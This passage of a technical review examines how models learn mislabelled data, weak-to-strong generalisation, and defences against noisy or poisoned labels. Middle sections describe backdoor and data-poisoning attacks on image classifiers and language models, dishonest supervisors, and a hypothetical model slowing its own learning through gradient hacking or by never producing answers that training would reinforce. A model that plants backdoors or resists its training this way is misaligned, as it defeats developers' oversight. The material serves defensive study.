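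They then fine-tuned whole models on six sets of labels for each task, all with the same error rate. One set contained a weak model's own mistakes. For the other five, they started from the true labels and flipped some of them:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where a strong model trained on the truth was least confident
- where that model was most confidently correct

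How the student's agreement with its labels changed during training depended on the type of error. When the labels contained a weak model's mistakes, the student often improved at first and then learned the mistakes. It learned errors on the longest prompts much faster. When the errors were random, it often kept improving throughout training and never learned them.

Prompt length has the same role here as the watermark. It has nothing to do with whether an answer is true, but a model can easily detect it, and every one of the longest prompts had a wrong label. Flipping the labels of the most confidently correct examples also follows a rule, because the model's own confidence predicts where the flips are. A student could in principle learn to invert its answer whenever it is sure. Still, this looks closer to the Sydney case, since each flipped label contradicts something a strong model easily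 gets right.

### Which errors a student inherits

A supervisor's mistake reaches the student only to the extent that the student's training can reproduce it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact result for squared loss and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a linear layer on frozen features. If such a student fits its labels as closely as its features allow, it inherits all of the supervisor's error that those features can express and none of the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

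Their results also cover gradient descent that starts from zero and stops at a fixed step, which ties inheritance to learning speed. In the kernel account, the student has taken over a share

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of any error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ after k steps of size η. After 100 steps of size 0.005, that is 99% for the rate of 8.91 in the watermark example and 0.5% for the rate of 0.01. So an error that the student learns quickly is also one that early stopping fails to keep out.

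Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, a supervisor's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with its value to the student when errors pointed evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when the errors were structured. The theory covers ordinary fine-tuning only if a linear approximation holds.

Mistakes can be concentrated on one kind of input and still be slow to learn. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for inputs made of three patches, two with a signal about the label and one with noise. Some signals are easy to learn and some are hard, as a dog's face might be easier to learn than its tail. The supervisor is a linear network, which can't use the hard signals because each appears with both a positive and a negative sign and the two cancel out. It therefore correctly labels nearly every input that has an easy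 signal, but does no better than chance on inputs with only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds.

According to the theorem, there is an early step at which the student predicts the true label of every training example. It then fits all of the correct labels and none of the flipped ones, so the loss separates the two groups perfectly. This is possible because some inputs contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly, and the student also learns the hard signal from them. On inputs with only the hard signal, the student's predictions then contradict the supervisor's wrong guesses.

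The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Inputs with both kinds of signal greatly outnumber those with only hard ones.
- Easy signals are stronger or more frequent than hard ones.
- The student has enough data for the signals to outweigh the noise.
- The student's initial weights and step size are small.
- The supervisor is about as good as a linear network can be.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about inputs with both signals, which ensures that most examples with a hard signal have correct labels. This is the favourable version of the watermark example, where the wrong labels are in the minority. The student starts from random weights, like the networks in the earlier theorems.

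In a simulation, Oh and colleagues trained a student on 20,000 labels from a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy. The student became almost perfect on new data while matching only about as many training labels as were correct. With further training, it fitted more of the labels and became less accurate on new data. Oh and colleagues have not proved this decline, but they attribute it to the gradients of the flipped labels becoming dominant, as in the linear theorem on early learning. On altered images of handwritten digits, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The variation between runs was about as large as these differences.

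A student that can copy its supervisor perfectly may still differ from it on new data. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analyse a linear student that can represent its supervisor exactly and fits all of its labels, even though those labels are barely better than guesses. With enough labels, the student's accuracy on new inputs still approaches 100%. In contrast, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that in linear regression the student beats its supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels, and inherits the supervisor's noise when there are too many. The results probably differ because Wu and Sahai's student always has more features than labels, so the labels never fully determine its weights. Burns and colleagues also expect a student with unlimited labels to imitate its supervisor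 perfectly.

Knowledge from pretraining helps against a biased supervisor, but only up to a point. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of the language models Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B on weak labels for harmlessness. Early checkpoints failed, but results improved rapidly with more pretraining and then leveled off. The paper attributes this limit to the supervisor's bias, which more pretraining did not remove.

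### True answers against consistent false ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on contradictory answers to test which kind of falsehood they come to prefer. He wrote 5,000 mathematics problems and included each one twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a false one. The errors were random in some datasets, while in others a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

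The obvious test is to check whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the false one. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives half of its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among twelve false ones. The correct solution wins every comparison with a single rival, although the model has no preference for truth. He therefore adds up all the false solutions that the error generator could have produced:

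share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share of the probability. Smaller models showed no preference for it on the same data, partly because they assigned some probability to solutions they had never seen. With a consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. It fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter solutions get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. The model therefore preferred the correct solution only when the errors were random.

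Krestnikov then varied how predictable the errors were but scored them against the same set of possible false solutions. In the learnable version, one visible digit in the problem determined which of ten offsets the false answer contained. The table gives the average share of the correct solution.

| How the false solution was chosen | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
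| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By a digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false one that the digit selected, so the last row does not mean that the models gave the false answer more probability. They spread the probability outside this pair over other false solutions, and the row may only reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic.

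One consistent rule gave a different result. It added a constant to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, and the correct solution then had a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. He also withdrew an earlier claim that models filter out false rules more strongly when those rules take longer to describe, because the effect disappeared once he counted all possible false solutions.

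Frequency mattered much more for consistent errors than for random ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one had a share of 36.1%, well above its 20% frequency. When 80% of the solutions followed a false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

These results measure which answers the models preferred at the end of training, not how fast they learned each one. A model might learn a consistent false rule late and still learn it completely, so its final preference may not reflect learning speed. The models also saw both answers to each problem in the same run and had no earlier belief about either. Still, the difference between scattered and consistent errors matches what the kernel account predicts about speed.

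### Whether people err at random or by rule

AI safety researchers disagree about which of these cases human supervision resembles. Optimists point out that networks stay accurate under heavy label noise, and that stronger students copy fewer of their supervisor's errors. Pessimists reply that people make systematic mistakes, such as preferring long or flattering answers, and that a model predicts human labels best by reproducing those mistakes.

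Both sides can cite Burns and colleagues. On a rough reading of their graphs, one supervisor was right on about 60% of the language questions, and a mid-sized student repeated 70% of its mistakes and departed from 10% of its correct answers. The student would then be wrong on 34% of all questions, including 28% where the supervisor was also wrong. Without a comparison to a student trained on true labels, that 28% is an upper limit on the damage from imitation. A student trained on true labels would also get many of those questions wrong, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

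*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence about people. The researchers paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image, and the training images of CIFAR-100, with one worker per image. A single worker's label was wrong for about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the majority vote was wrong for 9%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles in about 25% to 30% of cases and often mistook one animal for another, but the remaining errors were rare and spread fairly evenly over the classes. The chance of an error also depended on the individual image, not just its class.

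Suppose workers label 30% of trucks as automobiles, and the model can't predict which trucks they will mislabel. It then minimizes its loss by giving "automobile" a probability of 0.3 for every truck. The loss levels off at 1.2 on the wrong labels and 0.36 on the correct ones. If workers gave the wrong label only 2% of the time, its loss would level off at 3.9. A predictable mistake that is less common than the correct label therefore weakens the signal without reversing it, and the model's top answer remains correct.

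The signal reverses when wrong labels outnumber correct ones for a kind of input. In CIFAR-100, the label that workers most often gave to images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. A model that learned from these labels alone would fit the wrong answer first and assign the correct labels low probability. This suggests that the two sides of the dispute should instead ask whether people are wrong more often than right on some kinds of input, and whether the model can recognise those kinds. Human errors are clearly predictable to some extent.

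A more capable model may detect more of these patterns. Suppose workers label most blurred trucks, but few sharp ones, as "automobile". The wrong label is in the minority across all trucks, but a model that detects blur can distinguish a group in which it is the usual label. Chibane and colleagues expect errors on images that are hard for people to be more difficult to correct than random slips, and this is one way that could happen.

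Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise human errors more easily than artificial ones at the same error rate. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) seems to conflict with this, because it found that a larger share of the artificial wrong labels had low memorisation scores. This score is high when a network gives an example's label only if it has trained on that example. It is low if the network would have given the label anyway, or if it never learns the label. The two results could both be right if the network never learned many of the artificial labels. In that case, human errors are easier to learn than artificial ones, and tests with artificial errors overstate how well learning speed would work on real annotators' errors.

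### Learning to predict the supervisor

In the extreme case, the model learns to predict what the supervisor will say about each example, whether or not it is true. Every label, including the wrong ones, then fits a single rule. Christiano and colleagues worried about a reporter that does this.

The hundred-example model can represent this too. Suppose the model already has a feature s that equals the supervisor's answer for each example, +1 or −1, and let the kernel be

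K = 11ᵀ + ssᵀ + 0.01·I.

The error on the ninety correct labels now shrinks at a rate of 180.01, and the error on the ten wrong labels at 20.01. The model still learns the wrong labels more slowly, because only one of the two shared features supports them. But their error falls from the first step instead of rising at first, and it halves within seven steps. This difference is much harder to notice than a delay of 11,800 steps.

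Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt. After each question they added a sentence such as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", depending on the weak model's label, and asked the student what it thought. On average, the student recovered 0.002 of the gap, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident disagreement raised this only to 0.046. The student had the same pretrained knowledge in both versions, but training no longer elicited it when copying was trivial.

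Real prompts rarely contain the supervisor's answer, but a language model may be able to predict it, because pretraining largely teaches the model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues name this as a major difference between their experiments and the situation they want to understand, in which the supervisors are human. Their large models had never been trained specifically to predict the output of small ones, so the small models' mistakes may have been unusually hard to imitate. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors may therefore not extend to human supervisors, whose mistakes a large model has had more opportunity to learn.

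## Deliberate manipulation of learning speed

Someone who wants a model to learn something false may also be able to affect how quickly the model learns it. A supervisor can lie about the labels, and an outsider can plant examples in data that the developer collects. In theory, a model could also influence its own training. Researchers have measured learning speed mainly for planted examples. Models tend to learn these unusually fast, whereas the usual warning sign is slow learning.

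### Planted examples that a model learns too fast

Most of this research concerns backdoors. An attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, with an answer the attacker has chosen. The trained model gives that answer when the trigger appears and otherwise behaves normally.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images fell fastest for the most effective attacks, and it fell faster when a larger share of the images was poisoned.

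A trigger speeds up learning the same way the watermark in the previous section does. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this speedup, because a trigger the model learned slowly would either fail or need many more poisoned examples.

In two of the nine attacks, the attacker alters the images but leaves every label correct. The model still learned those images faster than clean ones, so fast learning indicates a shared shortcut, not a false label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without further assumptions, there is no real boundary between a trigger and a natural feature. It therefore assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If some natural feature is stronger, a defence based on this assumption could remove honest examples.

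Language models show the same reversal. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, some of which contained a nonsense word or a fixed sentence as the trigger. The model learned the backdoor much faster than it learned to classify reviews. Their explanation is that neural networks tend to learn functions that vary slowly with the input before those that vary quickly. A backdoor is an extreme case of slow variation because, when the trigger is present, the answer stays the same whatever else the review says.

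### Isolating and unlearning the fastest examples

Removing the examples with the lowest loss early in training is a poor defence against poisoned data. When Li and colleagues picked out the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, only 26% of them were poisoned. By then the model had also learned many clean images. Some poisoned images still had a high loss, and several attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a filter that misses some may not stop the attack.

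Their defence has four stages:

1. For 20 epochs, train normally on examples with a loss above 0.5, but reverse the gradient step when the loss is below 0.5. This keeps the loss on clean examples from falling much further.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, keep lowering the loss on the other 99% while *raising* it on the 1%.

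As written, the rule in the first stage should push the loss on poisoned examples back up too. Li and colleagues say that these examples escape because their loss falls so quickly. Whatever the reason, all of the isolated images were poisoned in a test with one of the simpler attacks. The last stage can work with so few examples because all the poisoned examples share a trigger, so unlearning it on some weakens it on the rest.

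Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the trigger's average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. It worked less well when the trigger blended into the image's background or combined ordinary features, and in the worst case the trigger still succeeded 29.8% of the time. With 70% of the data poisoned, two of four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

On a completely clean dataset, the defence lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Chen, Wu and Zhou later found a larger drop in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023). They tested the defence on nine attacks with a different network, and accuracy on clean images averaged 89.4%, compared with 94.0% without any defence. They attribute the drop to excessive unlearning, in which the last stage keeps raising the loss on the isolated examples after the model has stopped giving the attacker's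 answer. When they stopped unlearning each example at that point and improved the isolation step, accuracy was 94.5% and the triggers almost never worked.

### Planted data in language models

These defences assume that a noticeable share of the data is poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tiny share can be enough. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

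For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If a developer removed the fastest-learned 1% of that text, at most about one in 6,000 of the removed tokens would be poisoned. Pretraining also typically covers most documents only once, so each of those documents has a single loss value instead of a trajectory.

The poisoned documents might not be among the fastest to be learned. Each contained at least 400 random text fragments from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly can't predict which fragment comes next, so its average loss per fragment can't fall below about ln 200,000, or 12.2. The attacks on image classifiers used a single fixed answer, which a model can learn to predict with certainty. So how quickly planted data appears to be learned depends on what the attacker wants the model to produce.

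Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a separate pretraining experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the full training a model gets before release.

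Standard capability tests are unlikely to reveal this kind of poisoning. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data for 12 open models, and the models' scores on three common benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

Planted examples can also be harmless by themselves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. But a copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 others, written for other users without the German instruction, replied in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael.

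Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name always appears with the number task, so that data gives no basis for linking German to the name rather than the task. The clean data has the same task without the name. They observed a similar effect with false labels. They trained an image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that each had a white patch and the label 7. It extended the error to other kinds of digit with the patch only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

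This result weakens the argument that an effective attack must be fast to learn. The number lists contain no false claims and look like any others, so there is no obvious reason for their loss to fall unusually fast or slowly, though the paper does not report how fast it fell. The result also means a trial run on a suspicious batch of data may not show what the batch will do as part of a larger dataset.

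### A supervisor who lies

The experiments on label errors used random flips, honest mistakes or the output of weaker models, so they provide only indirect evidence about supervisors who lie. They suggest that a lie is easiest to detect when it is isolated and contradicts something the model knows, such as a label that gives Sydney as Australia's capital in a dataset that otherwise supports Canberra.

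A lie about something the model doesn't know contradicts none of its beliefs, so the model probably learns the false label about as slowly as it would learn the true one. This is a serious limitation, because developers need supervisors most for questions the model can't already answer.

If someone lies consistently in the labels, such as by always favouring one company's products, the errors follow a pattern, so the model can learn them quickly even if they contradict what it believed before training. But a person reading a sample of the labels is more likely to notice a consistent bias than a few scattered errors.

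Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, identified safety-related features in a reward model and used them to find the comparisons that most strongly trained it to score safe answers higher. Reversing the labels on a small share of these comparisons made newly trained reward models much worse at judging safety but hardly changed their scores on ordinary chat.

It is hard to predict how fast a model would learn such labels. They contradict clear examples of safe behaviour, so the starting loss should be high if the model already favours safe answers. But they also share a subject, which could help the model learn them as a pattern. Shi and colleagues did not measure how fast the labels were learned. They found that removing the comparisons with the lowest safety scores improved the reward model, so the same ranking can help both an attacker and a defender.

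### Honest labels that look false

If a developer automatically discards slowly learned labels, a manipulator can also get true labels removed by making the model learn them slowly. In the watermark example, the model learned the correct labels more slowly than the wrong ones once the wrong ones outnumbered them. A supervisor who provides most of the labels on a narrow subject could outnumber the honest labels with false ones in the same way, and the developer would then discard the only evidence of the lie.

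Detectors also discard clean examples when nobody is trying to make them look suspicious. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors in fine-tuning data by measuring how widely each example's gradient spreads over different directions. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method caught every poisoned example in all the reported tests. But on one set of questions its F1 score was only about 70% to 73%, so more than four in ten flagged examples were clean, and the method flagged roughly 9% of all clean examples. An older method based on clustering gradients flagged almost no clean examples on these questions but missed about 11% of the poisoned ones.

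The false alarms did little harm here, as the model's accuracy on clean questions stayed within two percentage points of its undefended level. They would matter more if the discarded examples were the only ones on some subject. According to *SAGE* (2026), filters that work without any trusted data also often discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisoned examples.

### Could a model slow its own learning?

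A gradient depends partly on the model's current parameters, so earlier training can affect how quickly the model learns something later.

Developers use tamper-resistant training before releasing a model's parameters so that later fine-tuning on chosen dangerous material makes little progress. One approach is to simulate such fine-tuning and adjust the parameters until the simulated fine-tuning mostly fails. Enough further training may still overcome the resistance.

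In the hundred-example model, a prediction that starts at 0.8 takes about 116 steps to fall below zero when the model trains on a single flipped label. If a developer has first reduced the gradient of that prediction to a tenth of its length, the kernel value drops to a hundredth and the same change takes about 11,600 steps. The model's answer and starting loss are the same in both cases, so the slower learning comes from the earlier training rather than a stronger belief.

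None of this is evidence that a model slows its own learning. To do so, it would have to recognise certain material during training and process it so that it produced almost no gradient, while working normally on everything else. AI safety researchers call this kind of interference gradient hacking. It remains hypothetical for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Gradient descent would tend to remove any mechanism that kept the loss high, unless the gradient for that mechanism was also close to zero.

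A model can manipulate its learning speed more directly in reinforcement learning, because it writes the answers that training then rewards or penalises. If it never produces a certain kind of answer, training can't reinforce that kind of answer. This could look like slow learning, but developers have no given label whose loss they could track.

### Checks that are harder to evade

One response is to flag labels at both ends of the speed ranking, because a detector that checks only one end can accept bad labels at the other. Chen and colleagues begin by treating the fastest 1% of examples as poisoned and the slowest 20% as clean. This is reasonable if backdoors are the only danger, but in a dataset with random label errors, many of the wrong labels would be in that 20%.

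Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) observed this problem in *Meta-Sift* when they tested a method that treats low loss as a sign of poisoning. On CIFAR-10 images with deliberately flipped labels, only 69.0% of the examples the method selected as clean were actually clean. Random selection would have achieved 83.3%.

A two-sided threshold flags examples learned unusually fast or unusually slowly, so it doesn't assume that either kind is safe, but it also flags legitimate examples that are unusually easy or rare. An attacker could also try to evade it with examples that are learned at a typical speed. In 2021, Li and colleagues found that two of the attacks they tested slowed the fall in loss somewhat, but wrote that it was unclear how an attacker could keep the loss high without controlling the training process.

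Comparing several models helps if their training histories differ. A label that one model learns quickly and another slowly deserves attention, because the model that learns it quickly may share the supervisor's error. Using models of different sizes is not enough, because models trained on the same poisoned text could all have the same backdoor. The 250 documents affected every size that Souly and colleagues tested. Models trained on separately collected text would be better, although a popular misconception may appear in all of that text.

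Starting from a different model can protect against some attacks. According to earlier work that Clarke and colleagues cite, hidden traits pass between models through data such as number lists only if both models start from the same parameters. A model from another family should therefore not pick up the German answers. Comparing a model's learning speed with another model's could also reveal tamper-resistant training, because an unmodified model would learn the protected material at a normal speed.

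The developer can check the supervisor directly by mixing in questions with known answers, without revealing which ones they are. If the supervisor lies on 1% of questions at random, 300 of these hidden tests have a 95% chance of including at least one lie. If the supervisor lies on one question in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 tests.

The known answers have to be right. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a detector that relied on 100 trusted images caught 99.95% of poisoned images, but only 3.11% after one poisoned image got into the trusted set. Human reviewers were much better than the automated methods at spotting changed labels, but were close to chance when the attacker had altered only the images.

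Hidden tests also work only if the supervisor can't tell which questions the developer can check. A supervisor who lies only about things the developer can't check would pass every test. If the model doesn't know the answers either, learning speed won't reveal those lies.

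## What to do with a flagged label

Even a good detector may flag more correct labels than wrong ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the correct ones. It flags 160 wrong labels and 490 correct ones, so its precision is about 25%. To reach 50% while catching the same 160, it could flag at most about 1.6% of the correct labels.

If the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, the detector may catch only 10% of them. It then flags 20 wrong labels and the same 490 correct ones, for a precision of 4%. The developer may not notice the difference, because the number of flags falls only from 650 to 510.

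### Preferences without a right answer

Nobody can calculate a detector's precision on most human preference data, because there is no correct answer to compare the labels with. A reward model gives each response a score r, and the usual loss on a comparison is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so training on a reversed label moves the scores in the wrong direction.

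In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool for detecting label errors, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The paper treats these shares as estimates of how many labels are wrong, but the data's format may explain much of the difference. The first three datasets include ratings of individual responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. The paper works with labels on single responses, so it presumably split each comparison into a "good" response and a "bad" one. If both responses were good, no model could tell from the rejected one alone that its label was "bad". A tool that couldn't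 predict such labels at all would mark about half of them as wrong, which is close to the figure for SHP.

Differences in taste can also produce flags. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes two reasonable replies to the same request, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. Annotators could prefer either. If every comparison in a dataset split people 61 to 39, a model that always predicted the majority's preference would mismatch 39% of the labels, even though nobody had made a mistake. Dropping those labels would train the reward model as if everyone agreed.

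Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such disagreements. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that a reward model disputed a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories of several open datasets, and takes this as support for filtering. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for cultural minorities and keeps only the labels that a general reward model disputes, because the others add little information about what is distinctive in the group's preferences. This method also keeps mistakes. If 10% of a group's labels differ from the general view for cultural reasons and another 5% differ by mistake, a third of the labels it keeps are mistakes.

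### Dropping and down-weighting

The simplest remedy is to drop flagged labels. SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues propose alongside their Cleanlab analysis, compares each label with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning and leaves out the labels that fit worst. The share it leaves out equals Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate.

They flipped 20% of the labels in the three datasets with few flags, then tested it on them. On HelpSteer, the reward model's R² rose from 0.09 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On PKU-SafeRLHF it rose from 0.64 to 0.77. They did not report results for HH-RLHF or SHP, where the same rule would discard 39% and 48% of the data. They acknowledge that the method may fail if an adversary's false labels follow the same patterns as correct ones.

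Down-weighting keeps the label but reduces its influence. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a probability ε for each comparison that something reversed the label. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p, the loss becomes

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies the label's gradient by

(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

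With ε = 0.2, a label to which the model assigns a 90% probability keeps 73% of its usual gradient, while one at 10% keeps only 23%. Down-weighting therefore favours labels that match the model's current predictions, even when ε is the same for every label. At ε = 0.5 a label has no effect, and above that training pushes the model towards the opposite preference.

Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is and how far apart the model scores them. The method can therefore capture that annotators make more mistakes on long responses, which a single error rate for the whole dataset could not. But the method cannot capture a bias *towards* the longer response, because these features are the same whichever response the annotator chose.

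### Relabelling with the model's answer

When a label has only two possible values, replacing flagged labels with the model's answer removes more errors than it adds only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. In the opening example, replacing them would correct 160 labels and introduce 490 new errors.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports how often people agreed with such changes. The project kept a preference label if two reward models agreed with it and reversed it if they did not. With two different models as the filter, people agreed with 69% and 72% of the labels it kept, but with 57% and 61% of the reversals. The paper concludes that the filter reduces systematic errors instead of amplifying them. The figures suggest a small improvement, since 100 reversals would correct about 57 to 61 labels and make the rest wrong. But an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the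 new errors share a bias, such as a preference for a certain style.

A third option is to treat a doubtful comparison as a tie. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) does this within direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, it measures a margin, which is how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than a frozen reference model does. A high margin counts as evidence that the label is correct, a low one that it is reversed, and one near the average that the responses are tied. The loss is a weighted mixture of one term that trains the model towards the label, one that trains it against the label, and one that keeps the margin small.

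This is close to using learning speed as a detector. If the reference is the model before DPO, as is usual, every margin starts at zero and measures only what training has changed. The main runs lasted one epoch, so the model had not trained on a pair before the method assessed it. A low margin therefore meant that training on the *other* comparisons had moved the model only slightly towards the label, or away from it. However, the method compares each margin with a running average, so some pairs always look suspicious, even in a dataset without errors. To limit the harm this causes, Cho and colleagues begin with ordinary DPO and then apply corrections mainly where the evidence is one-sided.

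Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, a judge preferred the new method's answers to those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. But with the smallest model, the new method did worse than ordinary DPO on two of seven benchmarks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the largest model in the main comparison, the new method led the best rival by 6.25 percentage points on one benchmark but only 0.25 on another.

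### The confidence loss

The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues tested in weak-to-strong training gradually mixes the student's own answer into every label:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, s) + α · CE(f, f̂).

CE is the cross-entropy, f is the student's probability for "yes" and s is the supervisor's. f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with the cutoff set so that half of each batch counts as "yes". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

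The formula is equivalent to training towards the target (1 − α)s + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, but the student's rounded answer is "yes". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.775. The target at this weight always favours the student's answer, however confident the supervisor is. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.55, which only slightly favours "yes".

When the smallest model supervised the largest, the student recovered a median of nearly 80% of the performance gap on the language tasks, up from about 25%. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor's labels it was trained on.

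The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and sometimes did not help when the student and supervisor were close in ability. Setting the cutoff also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", which is practical only for classification with few classes. A developer looking for one false answer among a hundred open-ended ones couldn't use the loss in this form.

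### Leaving the labels in place

Random errors may do too little harm to justify acting on flagged labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on clean labels averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. When half of the training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, the average was still 75.7%, even after five epochs of training.

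Early stopping also leaves every label in place, but ends training before the model fits the labels it learns slowly. Finding the best stopping point requires the true labels. When Burns and colleagues used their supervisors' labels instead, the gain on the language tasks was only about a third as large. Early stopping also prevents the model from learning rare examples with correct labels, and does little against patterned errors that the model learns early.

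They also tried training on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the *supervisor* was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were correct.

### Using a few clean labels

With a small set of clean labels, a developer can correct for the supervisor's errors without relying on the model's opinion of each label. CleanRM uses them to estimate two error rates for every response: μ, the chance that the supervisor calls a good response bad, and ν, the chance that the supervisor calls a bad one good. When the given label is "good", the corrected loss is

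[(1 − ν) · ℓ_good − μ · ℓ_bad] / (1 − μ − ν),

where ℓ_good and ℓ_bad are the ordinary losses for the two possible labels. The formula for "bad" swaps the roles. If the estimated rates are right, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label on average. The correction depends on how reliable the supervisor is on that kind of response. A label that contradicts the model doesn't lose influence for that reason alone.

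Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied by example. The table gives R² for the resulting reward models.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM (no clean labels) | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best earlier method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
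| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Even with clean labels, several older methods did much worse on HelpSteer than SelectiveRM, which used none. On UltraFeedback with a fifth of the labels flipped, CleanRM's R² stayed above 0.47 when its clean set was cut from 5% of the training data to about 1%.

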